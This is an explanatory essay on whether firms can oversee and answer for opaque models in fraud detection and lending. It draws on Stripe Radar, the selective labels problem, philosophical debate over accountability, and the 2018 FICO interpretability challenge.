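# Explainability trade-offs in high-stakes automated decisions: whether firms can oversee systems they choose to leave opaque

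## Explaining and overseeing an automated decision

Banks, payment firms and public agencies use statistical models to decide which loans to refuse, which payments to block and which people to investigate for fraud. A model turns data about a case into a number, and the organisation acts on that number, often before any employee has looked at the case. Some models are simple enough for a person to check by hand. Others are opaque, or "black boxes", meaning that people cannot follow how the model gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. Organisations often accept opacity in exchange for benefits such as accuracy, speed or the convenience of a vendor's ready-made product. These exchanges are called explainability trade-offs. People disagree about whether an organisation can still control an opaque system and answer for its decisions.

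### One blocked payment

*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects card fraud at a European retail bank. The system is a representative profile drawn up for analysis, and no particular bank runs exactly this one. Suppose a cardholder buys a camera late one evening from an online shop abroad. The bank's system has 200 milliseconds to deal with the payment. In that time, software turns the purchase into 87 features, which are the numbers and categories a model takes as input. Some features cover the purchase itself, such as the amount, the currency and the type of merchant. Others cover the distance from the cardholder's home region, the device, and how the number of payments on the card in the past hour, day and week compares with the cardholder's habits.

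The features go into a model made of 250 decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount is above a certain figure or whether the device matches the usual one, that ends in a number. The software adds the numbers from all 250 trees and converts the total into a score, here an estimated probability of fraud. A learning algorithm built the trees from past payments whose outcomes the bank knew.

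The bank must set a threshold before a score has any effect. If a payment scores above the threshold, the system either blocks it or sends it to an analyst for review, depending on the margin of confidence and the amount at stake. A case sent for review is called an alert. The camera purchase scores well above the threshold, so the system blocks it. If the cardholder was in fact on holiday and buying a camera, the block is a false positive, which means the system flagged a legitimate payment as fraud.

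The payment company Stripe sells a product, Radar, that works in a similar way. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar scores payments from 0 to 99, treats scores of 75 and above as high risk by default, and blocks those payments. The seller gets a one-line explanation that the charge was "too risky", though Stripe also offers a page with more detail.

The threshold for blocking a payment is a commercial decision. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, sellers choose between maximising protection, balancing risk against revenue, and maximising revenue. Stripe's models then set the cut-offs, and an optional control temporarily tightens them when Stripe detects an attack. An identical payment could therefore go through one day and be blocked the next, so explaining the block requires knowing the threshold as well as the score.

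### Interpretability and explainability

Someone looking into the blocked camera could ask how the model arrived at its score, or why the score was high. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, uses a different term for each question. Interpretability (the "how") is the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings, and explainability (the "why") is the extent to which someone can explain the model's output to a human.

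A single small decision tree is interpretable because anyone can trace its branches. Each tree in the bank's model can be six tests deep, so a tree can have up to 64 endpoints and the whole model up to 16,000. An engineer could print them all without learning anything more about the camera. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules at once. Such a model can still be explained by describing how it behaves. Under the institute's definitions, then, every interpretable model is explainable, but some explainable models are not interpretable. Both properties come in degrees, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept "to a certain extent" as the answer.

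Definitions of these terms vary. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, reverses the two, using "explainability" for how the system made a decision and "interpretability" for why. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which is close to what the institute means by interpretability. A bank's promise to its regulator that a model is "explainable" can therefore mean rather different things, depending on whose definition applies.

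Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes which features matter most across all payments and whether they raise or lower the score. A local explanation covers one output. The two can point to different features. Distance from home might be the most important feature across the bank's four million daily payments, while the camera purchase failed mainly because it was the sixth payment in an hour. A global explanation would be accurate, but it would not tell the cardholder why the payment was blocked.

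For opaque models, both kinds usually come from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the model's output afterwards. SHAP and LIME, the best-known tools, estimate how much each feature contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision. Mestre and colleagues give the example of a payment that would have gone through if the amount had been below £120 and the merchant's country had matched the cardholder's registered location.

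All such accounts raise the problem of faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list known weaknesses: explanations can misrepresent the model, change drastically after a small change in the input, and mislead while looking plausible. There is also no accepted standard for judging whether an explanation is correct or complete. An analyst can disprove a fraud score by calling the cardholder, but there is no comparable way to check an explanation.

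### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as credit-card fraud detection. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even when it is open to inspection. The third is complexity, which arises from how machine-learning algorithms work and the scale at which they must run. Burrell separates them because each calls for a different remedy. Publishing the bank's 250 trees, for example, would end the secrecy but would not reduce the complexity.

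Firms have some choice over all three, most clearly over secrecy. A bank decides what to disclose about its own model, and when it buys one it can negotiate for access to the documentation. But it may have little bargaining power, and vendors may refuse to explain how a proprietary model works or how they trained it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report a British survey in which half of the responding firms only partly understood the AI they used because third parties had supplied it. Fraud teams also have a decent reason for some secrecy, since fraudsters adapt to what they learn about detection.

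Lack of skill is partly within a firm's control. The firm can hire people who understand the model, and it can write to customers in plain language, but it cannot make its customers experts in statistics.

Firms choose how complex their models are, and Stripe has been unusually candid about that choice. In Stripe's *How we built it*, the engineer Ryan Drapeau recounts that Radar began with relatively simple models such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and moved in stages to deep neural networks, which pass the features through many layers of computation. Performance jumped with each change of architecture, but scores became harder to explain to users, which Drapeau calls a "tradeoff we came to accept". This is opacity by choice, meaning that a firm could reduce it by using another model, another contract or another disclosure policy. The choice may be a good one, but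 the firm cannot claim that the opacity was unavoidable when somebody asks it to justify a decision.

### Who needs an explanation

At least four groups of people have reason to ask about the blocked camera, and they need different answers.

A validator is an expert, independent of the team that built the model, who checks whether it is sound. Validators need a faithful global explanation, detailed enough to reveal, for example, that a fault in the training data has led the model to treat a whole category of merchant as suspicious. Readability matters less to them than accuracy. The case reviewer, the analyst who examines an alert, needs a local explanation that takes seconds to read and helps to distinguish theft from a customer's legitimate spending while travelling. Pointers to the evidence worth checking are more useful to the reviewer than a full account of the computation.

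The affected person wants to know what happened, whether it was a mistake and what to do next. A short counterfactual may help them more than a list of feature weights, as long as it is true and they can act on it. In a fraud case, the bank does not yet know whether it is writing to the cardholder or the thief, and an explanation precise enough to help one will help the other. The supervisor, meaning the public authority that oversees the bank, needs global explanations too, but mostly needs evidence about the firm: documentation, test results, and records complete enough to reconstruct a single decision months later.

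One explanation is unlikely to satisfy all four. Mestre and colleagues gave five explanation methods scores out of 5 for their value to compliance staff, users and developers. Simple rules extracted from the model scored highest for compliance staff, SHAP scored highest for developers, and counterfactuals and similar past cases tied for highest for users. The scores are based on the researchers' reading of the literature and expert judgement, and the researchers have not yet tested them with working analysts. The ranking is therefore less well supported than the general point that these groups need different explanations.

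### The four parts of oversight

Explaining an automated decision is different from controlling the system that made it. Oversight consists of testing the system before use, monitoring its results, correcting individual decisions, and being able to stop it.

Testing a model means running it on cases that have known outcomes and were not used in its training. Thresholds need the same kind of test. Stripe lets sellers backtest a threshold by applying it to past payments to see which ones it would have blocked.

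The bank keeps monitoring the model after launch because fraudsters change their methods, and a model that tested well in spring may do badly by autumn. The bank learns that it let a fraudulent payment through when the cardholder complains, but when it blocks a payment, often nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. Stripe deals with this by altering the reported risk score for a small subset of payments, which lets it measure false positives and gather data for later models. Some of those payments presumably go through despite a high original score, so Stripe accepts a little extra fraud to get this data.

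Correction applies to individual cases. On Radar, a seller who knows that a blocked payment was legitimate can add the customer to an allow list. This stops Radar from blocking future attempts with that card or email address, but it does not retry the original payment, so the customer has to come back and buy the camera again.

NIST's guidance includes the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in a system that departs from its intended behaviour. A bank that handles millions of payments a day must also decide what would replace a stopped model, since staff could not read every payment. Stripe's documentation shows one option on a small scale. In its example, a payment that Radar cannot score because of an error still goes through, marked "unknown" risk.

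A firm can test, monitor and stop a model without understanding how it works inside, provided the firm learns the true outcomes. Correcting a decision depends more on knowing the reasons for it, although a reviewer can sometimes rely on fresh evidence instead, such as a call to the cardholder. Accountability, which requires more than any of these, is the duty to answer for a decision to those entitled to ask and to bear the consequences if it was wrong. Those consequences can fall on a business that did not compute the score. Stripe computes it, but its terms leave the seller "ultimately responsible" for the payments it accepts, including fraudulent ones that Radar let through.

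### The arithmetic of rare events

How much of this work people can do by hand depends on how rare fraud is. The bank in the profile handles 4.2 million transactions a day, of which 3,360 (0.08%) are fraudulent and 4,196,640 are legitimate.

Two measures describe how well a system finds fraud. Recall is the share of true frauds that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. If the system has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one legitimate payment in a hundred, it flags about 2,690 frauds and about 42,000 legitimate payments. Its precision is then 2,690 divided by 44,690, or roughly 6%, so about fifteen of every sixteen flagged payments are legitimate. To spend five minutes reviewing each alert, the bank would need more than 450 analysts working eight-hour days.

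The cause is the imbalance between the groups. Legitimate payments outnumber frauds by about 1,250 to one, so a tiny error rate among the legitimate ones swamps a high success rate among the frauds. In general:

precision = (recall × fraud rate) ÷ (recall × fraud rate + false-positive rate × (1 − fraud rate))

Overall accuracy, the share of payments the system classifies correctly, is useless here. A system that never flagged anything would be 99.92% accurate, while the one just described is about 99% accurate.

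The false-positive rate therefore matters a great deal. Drapeau puts Radar's at 0.1% of legitimate payments, and the performance that Mestre and colleagues assign to their model implies a rate of about 0.03%. Applying both rates to the same bank gives the following figures.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Frauds flagged per day | Legitimate payments flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
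| 80% | 1% | 2,690 | 42,000 | 6% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 2,690 | 4,200 | 39% |
| 83% | 0.03% | 2,790 | 1,140 | 71% |

Fraud may also be rarer than the profile assumes. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, fraud made up 0.015% of card payments by number in 2024, and 0.068% of remote card payments, which are mostly online. The profile's fraud rate is close to the rate for remote payments. At the rate for all card payments, the system with 80% recall and 1% false positives would have a precision of just over 1%.

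These numbers also show why firms pay for small gains in accuracy. The average fraudulent card payment in the EBA's data was €76. One extra percentage point of recall would catch about 34 more frauds a day at this bank, worth about €2,600, or €930,000 a year. Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.9% would spare about 4,200 legitimate payments a day. At the average card payment of €36, that is €150,000 of purchases a day, or €55 million a year. The bank's own gain would be smaller, since many customers retry a declined payment and the bank earns only a fee on each sale, but shops and cardholders would notice fewer declined payments.

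A firm can also move the threshold without engineering work, but a lower threshold stops more honest customers as well as more fraud. To reduce both errors, the firm needs better data or a better model. Stripe's engineers found in 2022 that simply removing one component of Radar would cut recall by 1.5%, which they rejected as "unacceptably large". If that means percentage points, the same loss at the bank in the profile would let through about 50 more frauds a day, or €1.4 million a year. The figure indicates how small a loss of accuracy a payment firm will refuse to accept, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the firm would lose with an interpretable model, because both versions of Radar that Stripe compared were already opaque.

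## The argument that accountability requires interpretability

A firm that keeps an opaque model because it is accurate still has to answer the people it turns down. In 2019, Apple's credit card business offered a woman one twentieth of her husband's credit limit. When she complained, Apple's representatives reportedly said that they did not know why, that they were not discriminating, and that it was "just the algorithm", according to the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm. People who cannot say what a decision was based on are in a poor position to deny that it was based on sex, although the reply does not prove that the limit was discriminatory, and someone else at the company may have known more.

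Cases like this one suggest an argument that firms cannot be accountable for decisions they make with opaque models:

1. To answer for a decision is to give the reasons for it.
2. A firm that acts on a model's output has no reasons for the decision except the model's.
3. If nobody can say how the output arose, nobody can give the model's reasons.
4. Therefore, if nobody can say how the output arose, the firm cannot answer for the decision.

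"The model's reasons" is shorthand for the factors that produced the output and how much each one mattered. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%, and an applicant scores 30%. Telling the applicant "your score was too high" only restates the refusal. The applicant wants to know what made the score high, and the lender can't explain that if nobody there can find out.

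The argument shows that accountability requires interpretability only if post-hoc explanations are too unreliable to count. Otherwise, the lender could use a faithful post-hoc explanation to learn how the output arose, even if nobody could follow the model itself. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations are unreliable in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which proposes using interpretable models instead.

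The word "reasons" is also ambiguous. Philosophers separate motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A loan officer might refuse an applicant out of dislike, even though the applicant's debts would have justified a refusal. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) concludes that black-box models do not meet the conditions for motivating-reason explanations, which assume a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and that explanation tools are better understood as giving causes. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) argues that a justification needs only normative reasons, so people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

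For the lender, this would mean showing that the refusal was right, however the model reached it. If staff can show this from the applicant's file, the firm can rely on their reasons instead of the model's. Showing only that the model is usually right would justify using it in general, but the applicant may still want to know whether this refusal was right.

### Errors that results cannot reveal

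Another version of the argument concerns oversight of the whole system. Firms often say that they judge a model by its results, but a lender can do this only for the loans it makes, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem (a label is the recorded outcome a model learns from).

A hypothetical lender earns £600 on each loan a customer repays and loses £5,000 on each default. A loan is worth making if the chance of default is below about 10.7%, so the lender sets its cut-off at 10%. Of 10,000 applicants, the model refuses 3,000, including 500 self-employed people. The model learned mostly from employees, for whom a month without a salary payment usually meant a lost job. The self-employed often have such months, and the model estimates a 30% chance of default for all 500. The lender cannot tell from its records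 whether the true figure is 30% or, say, 5%.

| | If the model is right about the 500 | If the model is wrong about them |
|---|---|---|
| Their true default rate | 30% | 5% |
| Loans the lender makes | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Defaults the lender records | 280 | 280 |
| Refused self-employed people who would have repaid | 350 | 475 |
| Result of lending to all 500 | £540,000 loss | £160,000 profit |

The records are identical in both cases. A default rate of 4% among borrowers looks healthy, and retraining the model on new loans will not help, because the lender makes no new loans to applicants like these. With an interpretable model, a credit officer could see the large penalty for months without a salary and ask whether it makes sense for a self-employed plumber. But the officer has to be alert, and even an alert officer can miss an error that looks sensible.

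The lender could also find the error by experiment. If it lent to 100 of the 500 self-employed applicants it refused, chosen at random, it would expect 30 defaults if the model was right and 5 if it was wrong. The test would cost about £108,000 if the model was right, and the lender would first need some reason to suspect this group. If it spread the 100 loans across all 3,000 refused applicants, only about 17 would go to the self-employed, with perhaps five defaults if the model was right and one if it was wrong. The lender would easily miss that difference unless it had already thought to look at the self-employed separately. Credit records can help when refused applicants borrow elsewhere, but they don't show how people would have repaid if every lender turned them down.

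Selective labels therefore give a firm a reason either to look inside the model or to pay for a test on people the model would refuse. Stripe runs such a test by altering the scores of a few payments. A firm that does neither doesn't know how often its model is wrong about the people it refuses, even if its results look good.

### Ignorance that a firm could have avoided

People usually accept ignorance as an excuse only from someone who could not reasonably have known better. A restaurant owner who never checks the fridge's temperature cannot plead ignorance when guests fall ill. Likewise, a firm that could have used a model it understood cannot excuse a bad decision by saying that nobody understands the one it chose. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) similarly write in a footnote to *Accountable Algorithms* that choosing a system that defies interpretation over one that people can interpret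 and govern "is itself a decision about the system's design". They do not think such systems should be forbidden for any particular purpose.

Under this principle, the firm is still to blame for its decision, whereas the conclusion of the numbered argument is that the firm cannot answer for it. The two conclusions are compatible because a firm can owe an answer that it has made itself unable to give.

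How much blame a firm deserves for using an opaque model depends on what it would have lost by using an interpretable one. Accepting some ignorance may have been reasonable if the interpretable model would have let through far more fraud or bad debt, but if it would have been almost as accurate, the firm gave up understanding for very little. People also disagree about whose losses count, because the firm gets most of the benefit of accuracy while the people it wrongly refuses bear much of the harm from opacity. A small bank that depends on a vendor has a better excuse than a large one that builds its own models, although the small bank still chose to buy the model.

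### Checking the procedure or the results

Kroll and his co-authors, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, think a firm can be accountable while much of its system stays secret. They aim for procedural regularity, by which they mean that the firm applies announced rules consistently in every decision.

A lender can use cryptography to prove that it made a decision with a model it had fixed in advance. Before taking any applications, the lender publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. Outsiders cannot read the model from the commitment, and the lender cannot later substitute a different one. After a refusal, the lender issues a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an outsider verify that the committed model produced this result from this application, without revealing the model. Designers can also build in an invariant, a property that holds for every input, such as that the calculation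 never uses an applicant's race, and let a regulator verify it.

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the source code would achieve less. The code of a machine-learning system shows the learning method but not the rule the system learned from the data, and even if the rule were readable, the applicant would not know whether the lender had used it.

Kroll and colleagues admit that procedural regularity does not guarantee good rules. The invented lender could seal its model, apply it faithfully to all 500 self-employed applicants and prove that it had done so, and every one of those refusals could still be a mistake. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, also objects that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. For instance, proving that race never entered the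 calculation does little to show whether the model used features that closely track race.

The philosopher Alex John London argues that firms should justify a model by its tested accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without being sure why it steadies mood, because they have evidence that the drugs work. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) quotes London's warning that, in fields where people know little about the underlying causes, putting explainability ahead of accuracy can harm "patients whose diseases go undiagnosed". On this view, the lender can answer the applicant by showing that its model predicts default better than any alternative.

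The comparison with medicine is helpful but makes the lender's case look stronger than it is. A clinical trial follows both treated and untreated patients, whereas the lender follows only the people it approved. An accurate diagnosis also benefits the patient, while an accurate credit score mainly benefits the lender. Some defenders of opaque models ask for more than a good test result. The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, whose view Buijsman also describes, require that experts have grounds to think the inputs bear on the decision. A system that inferred criminality from photographs of faces would fail that requirement even if it did well on a technical test.

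Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, doubts that "interpretability" has a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and thinks people can achieve the goals behind it by other means. Buijsman sets out three of these goals. The first is to justify relying on an output, and Krishnan considers a reliable process enough for that. The second is to detect discrimination, which a firm can do by comparing outcomes across groups. The third is to reconcile a model's output with a person's own judgement, which only requires the person to know which features the model considered.

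The point about discrimination is partly right. Without examining how its model works, the hypothetical lender could discover that it refuses self-employed applicants unusually often. But to know whether those refusals were warranted, it would need to know how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, and it doesn't have that data.

### Human decisions are opaque too

Firms that give up opaque models may hand some decisions back to people, whose reasoning is also hard to inspect. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to lend to a well-dressed young applicant than to an unshaven one. A loan officer influenced in this way might sincerely give the applicant's income as the reason, because people are often mistaken about their own motives and good at inventing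 reasons afterwards.

Zerilli and his co-authors support a right to an explanation from firms, but object to rules that demand an account of a model's "innards". When people justify a decision, even after months of thought, they usually name the factor that mattered most and defend it in a few sentences. Zerilli and his co-authors would expect the same of a model. Their reply therefore counts against requiring interpretability but is compatible with requiring explainability.

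Others have taken the comparison with people as a reason to worry less about opacity in AI. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out and rejects this argument, which has two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to ask for more transparency from AI. The second premise is open to doubt even if the first is true. If loan officers and models are equally opaque, one could just as well demand more transparency from both, for example by requiring officers to record their evidence before they decide.

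People and models also differ in practical ways. A biased loan officer affects only the applicants they review, while a faulty model affects everyone who applies. But a lender can run a model on the same application a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which is impossible with an officer. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend higher standards of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

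Psychology may explain part of the demand for interpretability. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions (reported in Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society). That would explain why the double standard feels natural, but it would not show that the demand on algorithms is too high.

### Why accuracy may not be enough

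The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation from the perspective of the person subject to the decision. According to Buijsman, she bases the right on "informed self-advocacy". People need to know the rules so they can plan, and they need to know what happened so they can contest a mistake. A self-employed applicant who learned that months without a salary had counted heavily could send in tax returns or complain that the rule was unfair. The applicant could do neither knowing only that the model was 96% accurate.

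In a 2018 article, the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas gave three reasons why people want explanations: they show respect, help people get a different result next time, and let people judge whether the basis for a decision was acceptable. They also warned that a description of a model may not be enough for that judgement, since a model can rely on a pattern that nobody finds intuitive. They therefore wanted developers to document why they built the model as they did. A lender could keep such records as easily for an opaque model as for a simple one.

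Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, tries to answer the defenders of accuracy on their own assumption that only outcomes matter. A model's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the final decisions, because people often make those decisions using the model's advice, and experiments have found them ignoring good advice and following bad advice. Institutions also improve by correcting their mistakes. A person can correct a wrong figure without knowing how the model works, but they need to know its reasoning to challenge it. If opacity makes it harder to judge advice and correct mistakes, a more accurate model can lead to worse outcomes.

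Buijsman acknowledges that in most experiments, showing people the importance of each feature, or a counterfactual, did little or nothing to improve their decisions. Buijsman argues that the tools failed to make anyone understand the model, so the experiments are weak evidence about the value of understanding. That may be true, but it makes the claim that understanding helps hard to refute, since any explanation that does not help can be dismissed as not a real explanation. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system produces better outcomes despite these problems, concern for outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

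The practical proposal is to keep opaque models away from decisions that people will want to contest. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose software scores each claim and automatically pays those with high scores. Employees assess the rest without help from the software and pay a sizeable share of them. Every rejection therefore comes from a person who can give reasons for it.

If the invented lender copied this arrangement, its staff would have to read 3,000 applications, which would take 1,000 hours at twenty minutes each. A lender might well manage that. The loans that staff approved would also show how some applicants above the 10% cut-off repay, which would shrink the blind spot. A bank that has 200 milliseconds to process a card payment cannot have staff review it before blocking it.

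### A panel of experts on oversight and explainability

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 30 experts, both academics and practitioners, whether they agreed that "effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." The magazine's *AI Explainability* reports that 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

Their main reason was that overseers need explanations to do their work. Linda Leopold of the clothing company H&M said that oversight relies on explainability, and Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that the human role shrinks to a "rubber stamp" if people cannot see how a system reaches its conclusions. Others said that explanations serve purposes that oversight does not. Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW noted that they help developers find faults and regulators check compliance, and Renato Leite Monteiro of the technology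 group e& linked them to autonomy and due process.

The doubts were mostly about what explanations can achieve. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank wanted people to specify what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose. Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki thought some modern systems were too complex for anyone to describe their behaviour clearly, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy". Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute took a middle position. She thought that oversight does not remove the need for explanations, but that strong oversight and expertise in the field must take their place where explanations are impossible.

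The statement claimed only that oversight *reduces* the need for explainability, so those who rejected it took a strong position. But the vote records the opinions of a panel that the organisers chose, and does not measure how overseers perform.

The panel also did not vote for interpretable models. MIT Sloan Management Review treats interpretability as narrower than explainability. Its recommendations include logging every change, providing confidence scores, and comparing the rejection rate in practice with the rate in testing. A firm could do all of these with an opaque model. The article also warns against "explainability theater" and says that overemphasizing explanations where practical limits make them poor can create a false sense of control.

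### Which premises evidence can test

Two claims in this debate are about what people owe one another. The first is that answering for a decision means giving the reasons for it, and the second is that avoidable ignorance is no excuse. No experiment can settle either claim, and legislatures and courts can give them legal force without proving them.

The premise that a firm has no reasons for its decisions except the factors behind the model's output has to be tested firm by firm. It is false wherever staff decide on evidence they gathered themselves. Case files could show that they do, as could a record of staff overruling the model mostly when it was wrong. If staff almost always agree with the model, that suggests they don't, unless the model is almost never wrong.

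People can say how an opaque model produced an output only if post-hoc explanations are good enough. Researchers can test these explanations on models simple enough to read, where they already know the correct explanation. They can also check whether people who see an explanation can predict the model's output for a slightly different case. If explanations consistently passed both tests, that would weaken the case for interpretable models but not the case for explaining decisions.

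The argument from selective labels would be weaker if lenders regularly caught such errors through random approvals or credit records, or if experts who could read every line of a model still missed its flaws.

The charge of avoidable ignorance holds only if the firm could reasonably have had an interpretable model. A firm could rebut the charge by showing that it had seriously tried to build one from the same data and that the result was much less accurate.

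## The 2018 FICO loan-data challenge: what an interpretable model costs in accuracy

Firms that use opaque models usually say they need the accuracy. In 2018, the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the most widely used consumer credit score in the United States, ran a contest that let outsiders test this on real loan data. It released records of homeowners who had applied for a home-equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against the value of their home. According to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), there were 10,459 records, for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000. Each record had 23 features from credit bureau files, such as the age of the applicant's oldest account. Teams had to predict whether each applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account.

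Accounts of the challenge's instructions differ. FICO says it asked for models with "both high accuracy and explainability". Cynthia Rudin, who entered with a team representing Duke University, recalls in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that entrants were told to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Her team instead entered a model that people could read in full. According to the abstract of We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the team "did not follow the rules" but won one of the prizes, the FICO Recognition Award.

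First prize also went to an interpretable model, IBM's entry, which consisted of two rules with three conditions each (*AI Explainability 360*, 2021). As IBM's researchers understood the judging, FICO showed data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions, asked them to work out what the model would predict, and took into account how long they needed. Six conditions are quick to read and apply, so the test suited IBM's model.

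### The Duke model and its rivals

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the Duke model, which sorts the 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history. Each feature earns points according to the range its value falls in. The model adds up the points within a group and converts the sum into a probability of default based on that group alone. It then takes a weighted sum of the ten probabilities and converts that into the applicant's final risk.

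The "external risk estimate" feature shows how the points work. An applicant gets 1.8 points for an estimate below 64, 1.0 for 64 to 70, 0.3 for 71 to 75, −0.3 for 76 to 80 and −1.1 for 81 or more. The team forced the points to fall as the estimate rises, so that a better record can never make an applicant look riskier. But the estimate itself summarizes other risk markers, and a reader of the model can see how much it counts but not how it was calculated.

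Chen and colleagues compared their model with opaque ones by splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each part in turn. Besides accuracy, they reported the AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The main opaque model in the comparison was built with XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees.

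| Model | Interpretable? | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer model | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost | No | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Neural network with two layers | No | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Rule set built with IBM's method | Yes | 71.1% | 0.621 |
| XGBoost on the original features | No | 70.9% | 0.782 |

The interpretable model had slightly higher measured accuracy, but the difference is too small to mean much. With about 10,000 applications, chance alone typically moves a measured accuracy of 74% by about 0.4 percentage points. The opaque models had no visible advantage on these data.

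IBM's rule set was easier to understand than Duke's entry, but it did worse, especially on AUC. It only sorts applicants into "likely to repay" and "likely to default", so it cannot rank the people within each group. That makes it less useful to a lender, which needs such a ranking to move its cut-off or charge riskier borrowers more.

Preparing the data mattered more than the choice among the best models. The team had divided each feature into ranges before training, and XGBoost gained 2.3 percentage points when trained on these ranges. A bank that compares a model trained on carefully prepared data with one trained on hastily prepared data can easily mistake the effect of the preparation for accuracy lost to interpretability.

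The contest data also suited simple models. In their original entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the Duke team pointed out that every feature already had a clear meaning and that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data.

### How an additive model works

The Duke model is a relative of the generalised additive model, in which the score is a sum of one curve per feature:

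score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a starting value, x₁ is the applicant's value for the first feature, and f₁ is a function that turns this value into a contribution to the score. In logistic regression, every such function is a straight line, but an additive model lets them curve, so going from no missed payments to one can count for more than going from five to six. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability.

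Suppose the invented lender with the 10% cut-off uses an additive model with three features, and a self-employed plumber applies.

| Feature | The plumber's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −3.00 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 45% | +0.40 |
| Months without a salary in the past year | 4 | +1.90 |
| Type of employment | Self-employed | −0.15 |
| Score | | −0.85 |

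A score of −0.85 means a 30% chance of default, so the lender refuses the loan. A credit officer can see that the months without a salary caused the refusal, because without their contribution the score would be −2.75 and the chance of default 6%, below the cut-off. The model calculates the score from these same contributions, so the explanation is faithful by construction. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls such explanations "exact".

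A purely additive model has to treat months without a salary the same way for everyone. Designers can relax this by adding terms for pairs of features. A term for salary gaps combined with self-employment could contribute −1.90 for the plumber and cancel the penalty. But an algorithm can learn such a term only from data on enough self-employed borrowers, and this lender refuses them. An officer who knew how plumbers are paid would have to correct the curve by hand.

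The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, is an additive model built by boosting, which means correcting its own errors in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors using one feature, and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the score. It cycles through all the features this way thousands of times. Adding together all the trees for a feature gives that feature's curve. The algorithm can then add terms for the most useful pairs of features. XGBoost also corrects errors tree by tree, but each of its trees can test several features, so nobody can separate the result into one curve per feature.

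People can learn from the curves before they use the model. In *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a financial risk benchmark, one curve showed the estimated risk jumping once the gap between an invoice and the goods received passed a critical amount. An auditor can judge whether that jump makes sense. Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine to select welfare applications for investigation.

An additive model can still be too large to read. One with 87 features has 87 curves and perhaps dozens of pair terms, and few people would go through them all. When two features carry much the same information, the algorithm may also split the effect between them arbitrarily, so neither curve means much on its own.

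### Rudin's proposal

Rudin considers a rule that would bar firms from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs just as well. A seller of opaque models would have to show that no such alternative exists.

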